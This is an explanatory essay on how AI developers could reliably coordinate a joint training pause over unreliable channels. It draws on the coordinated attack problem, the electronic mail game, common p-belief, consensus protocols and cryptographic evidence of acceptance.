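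The first premise is the least realistic for large companies. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* calls the classic model "very weak" because it allows every link to fail in every round of messages. Two developers with telephones, lawyers and offices in the same city would be unlikely to lose contact so completely. But a guarantee has to cover receipt as well as delivery, as the delay over OpenAI's email to the Australian government showed. If B doesn't read A's emailed proposal until after the effective date, the effect on the pause is the same as if the email had never arrived.

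Halpern explains that the second premise is meant to exclude trivial solutions. Generals who had always planned to attack at dawn wouldn't need a messenger. In AI policy, a trivial solution might be excellent. If a law required both developers to pause on 1 March, they could do so without communicating. But a conditional commitment includes the second premise, because it binds a company only if the company learns that the others accepted.

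A default date also makes the pause difficult to call off. Suppose A and B will both pause on 1 March unless they agree to cancel, and it is still unacceptable for one to pause while the other trains. The proof then applies with pausing and training swapped. If A cancels and its message goes missing, A trains while B pauses, and no number of acknowledgements can rule this out. This drawback may be worth accepting, since a pause that is hard to cancel seems safer than one that is hard to start.

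Giving up the third premise means accepting some risk. If A sends its text by three routes and each fails 1% of the time, all three fail once in a million attempts, provided that the failures are independent. They often won't be, for instance if all three routes lead to the same executive and that person is away. Halpern and Moses left the details of a scheme that works with high probability to the reader, because they considered it straightforward. Randomised protocols, in which the parties' actions depend partly on coin tosses, also accept some risk, since they make one-sided action unlikely but not impossible. The short pause gives up the same premise, but it reduces the harm to a party that pauses alone rather than the chance of that happening, much as Irving's limited pause by one company does.

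### Why people manage to coordinate anyway

The theorem shows that A and B can't guarantee that neither will act alone if they rely only on messages that may be lost and would do nothing if no messages arrived. It does not show that AI agreements are impossible.

People coordinate all the time without worrying about common knowledge. Friends arrange lunch by text message, and companies sign contracts by post. Halpern and Moses raised this as an objection to their own argument, under the heading "A paradox?", and replied partly that most tasks need less than perfect coordination. Fagin and colleagues add that the answer also depends on how finely one measures time. If A and B only care about pausing on the same day, they can ignore a few seconds' difference in when each reads a message.

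These replies work well when messages arrive a little late, but they don't help A and B when a message might never arrive. Fagin and colleagues note that the generals then can't even guarantee that they will attack within a fixed time of each other. So everyday coordination over unreliable channels must succeed for some other reason, and there seem to be two.

People accept some risk. Someone who texts "lunch at one?" and gets "yes" back goes to the restaurant. Her friend can't be sure she saw his reply, but he goes too, because the worst outcome is eating alone. Pausing alone is much worse in the example, at −4, so A has reason to want more confirmation than a diner does.

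People also rely on guarantees outside the messages. Fagin and colleagues list handshakes, conversations and the joint signing of a contract as standard ways of reaching agreement, all of which require the parties to act together. Executives who sign one document in the same room, as they did for the White House Accord, don't have to wonder whether the last acknowledgement arrived.

Distributed databases keep copies of the same records at several sites and can tolerate brief differences between them. The sites usually record an agreed transaction at slightly different times. Halpern and Moses describe the gap as a "window of vulnerability", during which the sites may hold inconsistent histories. The histories match again once every site has recorded the transaction. A and B could tolerate a similar window of a few hours on the effective date, as long as something other than their own acknowledgements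 ensured that it closed.

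## Which assumptions about messages and clocks make joint action possible?

Developers A and B can't be certain of pausing together if any message may go missing and neither will pause without hearing from the other. How close they can get depends on what else they can assume about the channel. The table lists these assumptions from weakest to strongest.

| What A and B can assume | What they can achieve |
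|---|---|
| An opponent may block any message, but has to plan in advance | After R rounds of messages, a risk of a one-sided pause of at most 1/R |
| Messages go missing at random and independently | A risk that shrinks quickly with each extra copy |
| Every message arrives, but may take any length of time | Both pause eventually, perhaps months apart |
| Every message arrives within a known time, and the clocks nearly agree | Both pause at a stated time, a few minutes apart |

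### An opponent who can block any message

Suppose a saboteur controls the line between A and B and wants one of them to pause alone. If A and B follow a fixed rule, such as pausing once six messages have arrived, the saboteur knows exactly which message to block. In 1996 the computer scientists George Varghese and Nancy Lynch published a protocol that takes this knowledge away by making the rule random. For two companies it works like this:

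1. A and B agree on a number of rounds, R. In each round, each company sends the other everything it has seen so far.
2. Before the first round, A secretly picks a threshold between 1 and R, with every whole number equally likely, and includes it in its messages.
3. Each company keeps a level, which starts at 0. When a message arrives, the company sets its level to one more than the highest level the other has reported.
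4. After the last round, a company pauses if it knows that both are willing, knows the threshold, and has a level at least as high as the threshold.

*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* proves that a company's level is the number of layers of knowledge it has, where the first layer is knowing that both companies are willing. The protocol therefore requires a finite, randomly chosen number of layers instead of common knowledge.

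The two companies' levels never differ by more than one. Say R is 10 and the first five rounds get through, so that both companies are at level 5. In round six B's message reaches A, but the saboteur blocks A's message to B and everything after it. A finishes at level 6 and B at level 5. What happens next depends on the threshold:

- If it is between 1 and 5, both companies pause (a 50% chance).
- If it is 6, A pauses alone (10%).
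- If it is between 7 and 10, neither pauses (40%).

Wherever the saboteur cuts the line, at most one threshold separates the companies, so the risk that only one company pauses is at most 1/R, or 10% with 10 rounds and 1% with 100. If every message arrives, both companies reach level R and are sure to pause. The saboteur can still prevent the pause by blocking every message.

The 1/R figure also depends on limits to what the saboteur can do. It has to choose which messages to block before the first round, and it can't read or forge messages or see A's random choice. If it learned that the threshold was 6, it could block the same messages as in the example and make A pause alone every time. A and B would therefore need to encrypt their messages, and A would need to keep the threshold from anyone who might leak it.

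Varghese and Lynch showed that no protocol could get the risk below 1/(R + 1), which left a small gap. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* closed the gap in 2026 by proving that no protocol can do better than 1/R. For two companies, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Let ε be the highest risk of a one-sided pause that the saboteur can cause. Whatever the saboteur blocks, A's and B's probabilities of pausing then differ by at most ε.
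2. If no messages arrive, each company pauses with probability 0, because it can't know that the other is willing. If all R rounds arrive, each pauses with probability 1.
3. Compare a case where exactly the first i rounds arrive with a case where only the first i − 1 do. Between them is a case where, after i − 1 full rounds, B's next message arrives and A's doesn't. A can't tell this from the first case, and B can't tell it from the second.
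4. A's probability of pausing in the first case is therefore at most ε higher than B's in the second. The same is true with the companies swapped.
5. It takes R such steps to get from no rounds to all of them, and each step adds at most ε. The total has to reach 1, so Rε ≥ 1, and ε is at least 1/R.

Reducing the risk to one in a million this way takes a million rounds. If an executive has to read and answer each message and a round takes a day, even 100 rounds take more than three months. Software could finish them in seconds, but the levels would then describe the information held by the companies' servers rather than what the executives know. The executives would have to authorise the software in advance to start the pause.

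Whether a saboteur can block both companies' messages in the same round makes a large difference. If at least one message gets through in every round, the lower limit on the risk in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* drops from 1/R to a constant times 1/3ᴿ, although Varghese and Lynch's protocol may not come close to that limit. In *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem*, Godard and Perdereau (2021) study the version without random choices under the same assumption and work out which patterns of loss still make agreement impossible.

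### Messages lost at random

Most lost emails were not sabotaged, so suppose that each message is lost independently with probability q. A has sent its proposal, and B has accepted it and will pause. B sends k copies of its acceptance, and A pauses if at least one arrives. B then pauses alone only if all k copies are lost, which has probability qᵏ. With a loss rate of 10% and five copies, this is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, which A and B would need 100,000 rounds to match against a saboteur.

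Whether a cleverer scheme can beat plain repetition depends on how many messages are lost. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2025) shows this for a similar problem, in which two parties each start with a preference and have r rounds to settle on one. If at least half of all messages arrive, no scheme beats repetition, which has a qʳ risk of disagreement, where q is the chance that a message is lost. If fewer than half arrive, the parties do better by each switching to whatever the other proposed. When their preferences differ, they then disagree only if both messages arrive or neither does. With a 90% loss rate, one round of this fails 82% of the time, compared with 90% for repetition.

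Their problem differs slightly from A and B's. In theirs, a party that hears nothing keeps its own preference, so a willing company would pause without knowing whether the other was willing too. The exact limit may therefore not apply to conditional commitments, but the case for sending copies probably does.

With more than two developers, a shared channel helps, such as a mailing list whose server delivers each message either to every other member or to nobody. If B hears nothing from D, B then knows that C heard nothing from D either. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyses such channels when senders don't find out whether their messages got through. One scheme for n parties makes r passes, using at most rn broadcasts, and reduces the risk of disagreement to q^(rn), where q is the chance that a broadcast is lost. For five developers and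 a 10% loss rate, a single pass of five broadcasts again gives a risk of 1 in 100,000.

All of these figures assume that losses are independent. Fraigniaud and colleagues' 2025 model suits temporary, unrelated failures, but many failures are related. Suppose A's whole mail system is down on 1% of days, and B sends all five copies on the same day. The chance of losing all five is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁵, or about 1%, which is a thousand times higher than with independent losses. Sending a hundred copies that day wouldn't get it below 1%. The problem is hard to spot, because anyone who only counted lost messages would find a loss rate of 10.9% instead of 10%.

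B can do better by sending one copy a day for five days. If outages on different days are unrelated, the risk falls to 0.109⁵, or about 1 in 65,000. B can also use routes that don't share a server, a building or a person.

### Delivery with no time limit

Now suppose every message is certain to arrive but may take any length of time. For example, B's chief executive reads all her letters but sometimes lets them pile up for months.

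If every message is eventually read, a message can create eventual common knowledge, which is impossible when messages can be lost permanently. When B reads A's message, it knows what A has accepted. If A sent the same message to C, B also knows that C has read it or eventually will. A and B can then guarantee that if one of them pauses, the other eventually will too.

But they can't guarantee that the second pause will follow within a week, or within any other fixed period, so B might join a year-long pause in its eleventh month. Suppose their rules did guarantee a week. If the last message to arrive before both companies paused, and every message after it, had been delayed much longer, the recipient would still have had to pause without it. As in the two generals' problem, it follows that none of the messages was needed. Halpern and Moses prove that such a channel doesn't help with coordinating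 within any fixed period.

Real delays usually follow some pattern, which helps. *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) examines delays with no upper limit but a known probability distribution. It finds that parties who need to act in a set order can do significantly better than if they knew nothing about the delays. For example, if delays followed an exponential distribution with an average of one day, only about 0.09% of messages would take longer than a week, a risk A and B might well accept.

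The prospects are worse if a company may drop out altogether. In 1985 Lynch, Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson proved one of the best-known results in distributed computing. As the University of Washington lecture slides *Randomized Consensus* state it, no protocol solves the problem of agreeing on a yes or a no if there is no limit on delays and even one party may crash. A party crashes if it stops responding for good. The parties agree if all those still running eventually reach the same decision, and that decision is one somebody proposed. The result applies even when no message is lost and nobody has to act at the same moment.

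A can't tell whether B is slow or has crashed. A may therefore wait forever for B, or decide without B and later receive a message showing that B decided the opposite. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that, for any protocol, some pattern of delays can keep both decisions possible indefinitely.

Bushkov and Guerraoui's *Safety-Liveness Exclusion in Distributed Computing* describes this as a conflict between safety (never reaching an invalid or conflicting decision) and liveness (always reaching a decision). A and B would presumably choose safety, because in the payoffs used so far, waiting forever is worth 0 to each of them, the same as not pausing, while pausing alone is worth −4.

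The theorem covers only deterministic protocols, in which nobody makes random choices. University of Washington slides describe a randomized protocol that avoids this limit. The parties first propose what they want, then propose random values until enough of the proposals match. This works if fewer than half of the parties crash. With two developers, the protocol fails if either one crashes, but with the regulator as a third party, it would still work if one of the three crashed.

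Even then, the agreement only covers the parties that are still running. If B's office has stopped responding but its data centres are still training models, A and the regulator could agree on a pause that B never hears about. This would solve the computer scientists' problem but not A's, since A only wants to pause if B does.

### Delivery within a known time

Suppose every message arrives within two hours. If A sends B a notice at 12:00, A knows at 14:00 that B has received it, even without an acknowledgement.

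This still isn't enough for common knowledge. Halpern and Moses give an example in which a message without a timestamp arrives either at once or after a fixed delay. If the delay is two hours and A sends the notice at 12:00, A knows at 14:00 that B has it. B can't tell whether the notice arrived at once, so it has to wait two hours after getting it to be sure that A knows B has it. The notice may have arrived as late as 14:00, so A has to wait until 16:00 to be sure that B's wait is over. Each further layer of "A knows that B knows" takes another two hours, so A and B never reach common knowledge.

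A and B do have ε-common knowledge that A sent the notice, where ε is a length of time, here two hours. This means that within some two-hour interval, each company comes to know that A sent the notice and that they have this ε-common knowledge. They can therefore act within two hours of each other, with A pausing when it sends the notice and B pausing when the notice arrives.

They can get much closer by writing the time in the notice. Suppose their clocks differ by at most five minutes. A's notice gives the time of sending, 12:00 on A's clock, and adds that it will reach B by 14:05 on both clocks. The notice may take until 14:00 on A's clock to arrive, when B's clock may already show 14:05. The effective date therefore has to be 14:05 or later. In general, it can't be earlier than

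time of sending + longest delivery time + largest difference between the clocks.

At 14:05 on its own clock, each company knows that the notice has arrived and that the other will know this at 14:05 on the other's clock. Halpern and Moses call this timestamped common knowledge. If the clocks agree exactly, it is the same as common knowledge. If they are within five minutes of each other, it gives ε-common knowledge with an ε of five minutes. Adding the time to the notice has cut the possible gap between the two pauses from two hours to five minutes.

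All four kinds of common knowledge have the same form. Each party knows the fact, and knows that the group is in this state, but they differ in when each party has to know it:

| State | When each party has to know | What the parties can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Now | Act at the same instant |
| ε-common knowledge | At some moment within an interval of length ε | Act within ε of each other |
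| Timestamped common knowledge | When its own clock shows the stated time | Act at that time on their own clocks |
| Eventual common knowledge | At some time | All act sooner or later |

For a conditional commitment, the important notice is the one that completes the agreement, usually B's acceptance. If the text already names an effective date, B has to send its acceptance at least two hours and five minutes before then. B can check this on its own clock, without a reply from A.

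The two hours have to cover receipt as well as delivery. If A and B had to allow nine days, which is how long news of OpenAI's email took to reach the Australian prime minister's office, a notice sent at 12:00 on 1 March couldn't take effect before 12:05 on 10 March.

A time limit is a strong assumption, and A and B depend on the channel's operator to meet it. If one acceptance in a thousand takes longer than two hours, one time in a thousand B may pause at 14:05 while A is still waiting. A late message is as bad as a lost one here, and B can again reduce the risk by sending copies.

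The five-minute difference matters much less. Halpern and Moses argue that parties can safely act as if they had common knowledge when nothing they will ever observe contradicts it. If a pause lasts for months, neither company is likely to notice that they stopped their training runs four minutes apart.

### What silence means

Once there is a deadline for replies, A can treat silence past that deadline as a refusal or as consent, provided that both companies agreed beforehand which it would be.

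Suppose silence means no. A proposes a pause, B pauses once it has sent its acceptance, and A pauses only if the acceptance arrives. If silence means yes, A's notice announces that both will pause unless B objects, and A pauses unless an objection arrives. With a 10% loss rate and one copy of each message, the results are:

| | Silence means no | Silence means yes |
|---|---|---|
| B is willing: both pause | 81% | 90% |
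| B is willing: one pauses alone | 9% | 10% |
| B is unwilling: one pauses alone | 0% | 19% |
| Who pauses alone | B | A |

If silence means no and B's acceptance goes missing, B pauses alone. B chose to accept and can reduce this risk by sending more copies. If A's proposal goes missing, the companies lose the chance of a joint pause, but neither pauses alone.

If silence means yes, A risks pausing alone while an unwilling B keeps training. This happens if B never gets the notice (10%), or if B gets it but its objection is lost (9%). An email that B received but didn't read would also count as consent. A can send more copies of the notice, but it can't make B send more copies of an objection. B also has little reason to do so, because A's pausing alone doesn't hurt B and may even help it.

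Silence therefore seems a poor way to accept a commitment initially. It makes more sense once both companies have accepted the text and need a message only to call off the pause. In a larger group, members can also pass on objections. Fraigniaud and colleagues (2025) analyse a two-round scheme that works this way if we read their "1" as an objection. Anyone who receives the objection in the first round repeats it to everyone in the second. If the group has n members and each message arrives with probability p, the chance that anyone misses the objection is at most n(1 − p²)ⁿ. For ten companies and a 10% loss rate, this is less than one in a million, again assuming independent losses.

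Silence also has the advantage that it can't get lost, as a message can. In an example from Halpern and Moses, two parties with matching clocks send each other an "OK" at regular intervals, and each continues only while it has received every OK due so far. Suppose companies A and B do this daily and agree to pause as soon as an OK fails to arrive. If A's Monday OK goes missing, B notices on Tuesday, pauses and sends nothing. A notices on Wednesday and pauses too. However bad the channel is, the two pauses start within a day of each other, and either company can trigger them by withholding its OK.

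This works because A and B have given up the premise that neither pauses if no messages arrive. As a result, they will sometimes pause by accident. With a 1% loss rate and two messages a day, an OK goes missing on about 2% of days, so an accidental pause would come after about 50 days on average. If each company sent two copies of every OK, the average would rise to nearly 14 years, assuming independent losses. Shared outages would make accidental pauses more common, but they wouldn't leave either company pausing alone, since both would hear nothing and stop.

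## When is it reasonable to act on incomplete confirmation?

Over a channel that may lose messages, companies A and B can make a one-sided pause unlikely but can't rule it out, so each has to decide how much doubt it can live with. Let b be what a joint pause is worth to A, c what A loses by pausing alone, and q the probability that B pauses. If A pauses, its expected payoff is qb − (1 − q)c. If it keeps training, it gets 0. A should therefore pause when

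q ≥ c/(b + c).

In the example, b is 1 and c is 4, so A should pause if it is at least 80% sure that B will, even without further confirmation.

The threshold depends heavily on c. If A can end its pause after two weeks when B hasn't joined, along the lines Irving defends, c might be 1 and the threshold 50%. If pausing alone would make A lose its lead for good, c might be 19 and the threshold 95%. A company probably can't estimate its c very precisely, and that uncertainty matters more than whether its email loses one message in a hundred or one in a thousand.

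The probability q also has to account for everything that could keep B from pausing. If A has B's signed acceptance but thinks there is a 10% chance that B will change its mind, no number of acknowledgements can raise q above 90%.

### Larger groups

With more companies, A needs to be surer of each one. Say A is 95% sure of each of the others, and their decisions are independent:

| Other companies | All of them pause | At most one drops out | Confidence in each that A needs, if all must pause |
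|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 99% | 93% |
| 5 | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% | 98% |

With five others, the chance that all of them join is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so A should keep training if the pause is only worthwhile when everyone joins. The others face the same calculation, and each has a reason to doubt that the rest will go ahead.

If the pause is still worth 1 to A when one company drops out, A has more confidence than it needs to act. Whether the pause keeps that value depends on which company drops out. It might be nearly as good without the smallest developer but pointless without the leader.

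The 77% also assumes that the companies' failures to pause are independent. If the companies would fail to pause only together, for example because the mailing list carrying the final notice failed, the chance that all five pause is 95%. Shared failures make it less useful for a company to send several copies of a message, but they can help a group act together. In *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, Coles and Shorrer find that parties may be able to coordinate when message arrivals are sufficiently correlated, because the parties are then less uncertain about which message failed.

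### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that A and B may never pause together, even if each accepts a 20% risk of pausing alone and their email loses only 1% of messages.

This version of the game is close to Morris and Shin's. Companies A and B both think there is a 90% chance that A's newest models are dangerous. A then runs tests that reveal whether they are, and only A sees the result. If the models are dangerous, the payoffs are those in the example. If they aren't, a company that pauses loses 4 whatever the other does. When the tests show danger, A's computer automatically emails B's, which automatically acknowledges the email. A's computer acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until a message goes missing. Each company then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides whether to pause.

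| What happened | Sent by A | Sent by B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Danger, and A's first message went missing | 1 | 0 | 0.900% |
| Danger, and B's first message went missing | 1 | 1 | 0.891% |
| Danger, and A's second message went missing | 2 | 1 | 0.882% |
| And so on | … | … | … |

Each row after the second is 0.99 times as likely as the one above it. The companies can work out what to do by starting at the top:

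1. If B's computer has sent nothing, B is in one of the top two rows. The probability that there is no danger is 10/(10 + 0.9), or about 92%, so B keeps training.
2. If A's computer has sent one message, A knows there is danger, but B's computer may have sent either nothing or one message. The probability that it sent nothing is 0.900/(0.900 + 0.891), or 50.25%. B would then keep training, so the chance that B pauses is at most 49.75%. A needs 80%, so A keeps training.
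3. If B's computer has sent one message, A's has sent either one or two. The probability that it sent only one is again 50.25%, and A would then keep training. So B keeps training too.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later row, so neither company ever pauses.

The probability is 50.25% at every step because it is always the chance that, when no reply arrives, the original message was lost rather than the reply. For a loss rate of ε, this chance is 1/(2 − ε), as it was for A's unanswered proposal, so it is always more than half.

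On average, the computers send 100 messages before one is lost. By then, both companies know there is danger, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still do nothing. A more reliable channel doesn't help, because the argument holds for any loss rate below the 10% chance that there is no danger.

This is more discouraging than the two generals' problem, in which the generals refuse to accept any risk of attacking alone, because A and B would be willing to take a small risk. But B's doubt when it hears nothing gives A a reason for doubt when it gets no reply, which gives B a reason for doubt one message later. Each doubt is large enough to stop a company from pausing.

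Morris and Shin attribute the failure to two features of the game. The players decide only after the messages have stopped, without having committed themselves beforehand, and each would rather the other took the risk of acting alone. If one owner ran both companies and lost 4 whenever only one paused, the best rule would be for A to pause whenever its tests show danger and for B to pause if it has received at least one message. With the numbers above, this rule has an expected payoff of 0.855, compared with 0.846 if A also waited for an acknowledgement.

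Separate companies could achieve the same result by binding themselves to that rule before A runs its tests. They could also agree on a penalty for training while the other pauses. With a penalty of f, continuing to train is worth −fq to A instead of 0, and the threshold falls to c/(b + c + f). A penalty of 4 lowers the threshold to 4/9, or about 44%. Since the chance that B received A's message is 49.75% when A gets no reply, A is then willing to pause, and the argument fails at the second step. Morris and Shin show that with a loss of this size, two players can coordinate under any system of messages if the prior probability of danger is high enough. If it is 99%, both can pause at least 95% of the time.

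### Why one message can work better than a hundred

Even without a penalty or a binding rule, A and B can succeed by sending fewer messages. Suppose A sends a single email if its tests show danger, and B sends no acknowledgement. A pauses if it sent the email, and B pauses if it received it. A is 99% sure that B has the email, well above the 80% it needs, and B is certain that A sent it. Both companies pause in 99% of the cases where there is danger.

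A knows no more about B here than it does in the electronic mail game just after sending its first message. In that game, A expects a reply, so not getting one cuts its confidence that B received the message from 99% to just under 50%. With a single email, A never expected a reply, so it learns nothing from not getting one.

Common p-belief distinguishes these cases. It is a weaker form of common knowledge that requires only a probability of at least p at every level. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) uses it to measure how close a group is to common knowledge. When a fact is common p-belief, everyone also assigns a probability of at least p to its being common p-belief.

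This last property makes joint action possible. Suppose both companies follow the rule "pause exactly when it is common 0.8-belief that there is danger". When that condition holds, each company assigns at least 80% probability to it holding, and therefore to the other company pausing. That is enough for each to pause, so neither has a reason to depart from the rule.

When the single email arrives, the danger is common 0.99-belief, meaning that each company is at least 99% sure of the danger, at least 99% sure that the other is this sure, and so on. In the electronic mail game, the danger is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more. Each further message adds another level of knowledge, but there is always one company that thinks the other is more likely than not a level behind.

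For a conditional commitment, B also has to say whether it accepts, so the exchange takes two messages, a proposal and an acceptance. A and B should agree that it stops there. B pauses after sending its acceptance, and A pauses if the acceptance arrives. If the acceptance is lost, B pauses alone, so the company that would lose less by pausing alone should send the last message. A company with a c of 199 needs to be 99.5% sure that the other will pause. It can't send the last message over a channel that loses 1% of messages, but it can safely receive it.

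Common p-belief isn't always enough when the parties choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin give an example that could describe two companies deciding how far to cut their training. Each wants to match the other's cut, and both want deep cuts when the danger is high and shallow ones when it is low. A sees the true level of danger, while B sees a report that is wrong 1% of the time. If B plans to cut by 100% when it reads "high" and by 0% when it reads "low", A's best cuts are 99% and 1%, because B's report may be wrong. B's best response to that is about 98% and 2%. Each further response brings the high-danger and low-danger cuts closer together until they are the same, so the companies end up ignoring the danger. This doesn't happen with a few fixed options, such as a full pause or none, as long as errors are rare enough. A pause agreement should therefore probably offer a few fixed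 options rather than a continuous range.

Morris and Shin also show that self-interested parties can fail to coordinate even when every message arrives, if they have no shared clock. Suppose A's notice takes either no time or an hour to arrive, with equal probability, and each company wants to avoid pausing alone, even briefly. However long B plans to wait after receiving the notice, A will want to wait an hour longer than that after sending it, in case it was slow. But B will want to wait as long after receiving the notice as A waits after sending it, in case it was fast. No pair of waiting times satisfies both, so neither company pauses. Stating an effective date in the notice avoids the problem if the companies' clocks agree.

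### Choosing whether to reply

Real companies choose whether to acknowledge a message, and doing so takes some effort. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (2001), Binmore and Samuelson include both features in their model and find several stable outcomes. In one, everyone ignores all messages. In another, the informed player sends one message, and both act if it arrives. In others, the players exchange longer strings of messages before acting. Binmore and Samuelson also test for evolutionary stability, meaning whether a way of playing would survive if some players tried another. This test eliminates the outcome in which everyone ignores messages, but not the ones with long strings.

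A and B could therefore get stuck with too many confirmations. If B's lawyers expect A to pause only after five messages, they will insist on five, which gives A's lawyers a reason to insist on five as well. De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, argues that sensible players would avoid this. In Binmore and Samuelson's game, a player can only reply to a message that has arrived, but De Jaegher also lets players write when they have heard nothing. In his example, a woman invites a man to the cinema. If the expected reply doesn't come and she writes again anyway, this suggests that she still wants to go, since she would have no reason to write if she planned to stay at home. He should therefore go too. But if an extra message works this well, the long string of confirmations is unnecessary. Of the outcomes De Jaegher compares, only those with one message,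 or one message and one confirmation, survive this reasoning.

De Jaegher's argument depends on the payoffs. Someone who stays at home gains nothing from the other person going to the cinema alone, so she has no reason to mislead him. But a company might gain a lot if its rival paused alone. If that were worth 2 to B, B would have reason to send A any number of encouraging messages and then keep training. His reasoning suits companies that fear pausing alone, but it would be dangerous to apply it to a company that hopes its rival will pause alone.

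Contract law has faced the same problem. As de Jaegher describes it, the postal acceptance rule binds people who accept an offer by letter as soon as they post the letter, even if it gets lost. The fear behind the rule was that the parties would otherwise keep demanding acknowledgements and never have a valid contract.

*Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2002) is less encouraging. It finds that coordination can still fail when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. It concludes that coordination may fail even when players can choose whether to communicate. AI developers arguably meet publicly but never all together, since different but overlapping groups of them signed the White House Accord and the Paris call.

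A mediator can help by informing both sides in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that, with such a mediator, the players can take the risky joint action if the rate of message failure is below a limit that depends on the payoffs. Suppose the mediator sends A and B separate notices, each lost with probability ε, and each company pauses if its own arrives. A company that has its notice is 1 − ε sure that the other has one too. If each company must be at least 80% sure before it pauses, this works for any loss rate up to 20%.

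### How people behave

In another paper, *Coordination, communication, and common knowledge*, Morris argues that these puzzles, though they seem remote, help explain how people actually coordinate under uncertainty. Psychologists have tested part of this claim by varying what participants know about each other's knowledge.

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, asked whether people treat common knowledge differently from knowledge that they merely share. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes the experiment, participants played bakers who could make hot dog buns, which paid off only if a butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would do so only if the price was high enough. Participants learned the price in one of four ways:

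- **Private knowledge:** a messenger told the baker but not the butcher.
- **Shared knowledge:** the messenger told both, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew.
- **One level more:** the butcher also knew that the baker would hear the price, but not that the baker would learn this.
- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

De Freitas and colleagues cite several studies in which people were much more likely to try to coordinate after a public announcement than after messages that gave them only a limited number of levels of knowledge about what the others knew. For example, people imagining themselves as hunters in a stag hunt were more likely to go after the large prey when a public smoke signal announced it than when they heard about it through a series of one-way messages. This fits the theory that a public signal can create common knowledge, which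 a chain of private messages can't create.

Partial confirmation of a joint pause could be more dangerous than none if it persuades some parties to act and not others. Suppose it left two companies each with an independent 50% chance of pausing. There would then be a 50% chance that exactly one of them pauses. If both companies had a 10% chance of pausing, or both had a 90% chance, the chance that exactly one pauses would be 18%.

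De Freitas and colleagues' own studies show that people judge one another's knowledge imprecisely. In the first, 60 participants read stories in which two people learned of an event such as a car crash. When both had seen it together, participants were on average 88% confident that one of them knew about it and 73% confident in a belief nested six levels deep. But when only one of the two knew that the other had learned of it, 23% of participants still thought that a belief nested 18 levels deep was justified. Two of the researchers made this mistake too, designing a question on the assumption that one-sided information supports two levels of belief, until the third noticed that it doesn't.

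These participants were members of the public recruited online, and the studies measured what they thought others believed, not whether they would act on it. Executives have more time, more advice and much more at stake, which could make them better at spotting gaps in a chain of confirmations or lead them to demand more confirmations than they need.

### Keeping options open

B may not reply because a message was lost, as we have assumed so far, or because it wants to decide later. It might be waiting for the results of its next training run, or for A to commit first.

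A can't be certain why B is silent, but it can work out the odds. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B is willing to pause, that a willing B would always reply, and that an unwilling B never would. If B is willing, A hears nothing only if its proposal or B's reply goes missing, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)². The chance that a silent B is unwilling is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − (1 − ε)²)).

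| Share of messages that go missing | Chance that a silent B is unwilling |
|---|---|
| 30% | 18% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

If a company doesn't reply to a proposed joint commitment, its silence is close to a refusal when the channel is reliable, but is little evidence of its intentions when the channel is poor. A reliable channel is therefore useful even if the company never replies. A company that wants to keep its options open benefits from an unreliable channel, such as a general inbox that nobody is responsible for, because others can't hold its silence against it.

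Silence is informative only if a willing party would have answered. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment to reporters about their 2023 commitments, but companies do that for many reasons, so a competitor couldn't have concluded much from it. If a proposal names a deadline and a person who must reply, silence has fewer innocent explanations.

B might give a warm but vague answer rather than stay silent or admit its doubts. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that it will want to keep training when the effective date arrives. If B admits this, A will be only 70% confident that B will pause, which is too low for A to pause. If B says nothing, A will probably take this as a refusal. A friendly statement of support for pauses in general may keep A hopeful without binding B to anything. A's best defence is to make clear in advance that it will treat anything other than explicit acceptance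 of the exact terms as a refusal, so that B gains nothing from being vague. If B's doubts are sincere, the agreement could let B withdraw until a week before the effective date, and A could wait until then to decide.

Even an explicit acceptance is weak evidence if B would benefit from A pausing alone, because B would then accept whether or not it intended to pause. A penalty for accepting and then continuing to train makes acceptance more believable. If A pausing alone is worth 2 to B and a joint pause is worth 1, any penalty above 1 makes B prefer to keep its word, as long as A can detect a breach.

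In a group, an open refusal is more useful than silence because the other developers can then consider a smaller pause without B, or ask what terms it would accept. If B says nothing, they don't know whether the pause would cover six companies or five, and each has to guess how the others interpret B's silence.

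## How can a sender prove that a commitment was received and accepted?

Suppose B accepts the pause and later denies it, or claims to have agreed to something milder. A must then prove what B accepted to the regulator, the monitor and the other developers. An email in A's files proves little, because computer records are easy to alter. Roe's *Cryptography and Evidence* studies the limits of using cryptography to turn messages into evidence that would convince an impartial adjudicator.

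### What signatures, hashes and timestamps prove

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash. If A and B each calculate the hash of their own copy and get the same result, the copies are identical. If someone had added to one copy that current training runs may finish, the hashes would differ.

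To sign a text digitally, B needs a secret key and a matching public key. B calculates the signature from the text and the secret key. As Even, Goldreich and Micali explain, anyone can quickly check the signature, but it is hard to forge without the secret key. For a timestamp, an independent service adds the date and time to a hash and signs the result.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
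|---|---|---|
| Matching hashes | Both copies have the same text | Whether anyone read the text or agreed to it |
| B's digital signature | Someone used B's secret key on exactly this text | Who used the key, and whether they had authority |
| Timestamp on B's signature | B's signature existed by that time | Whether A had received it by then |

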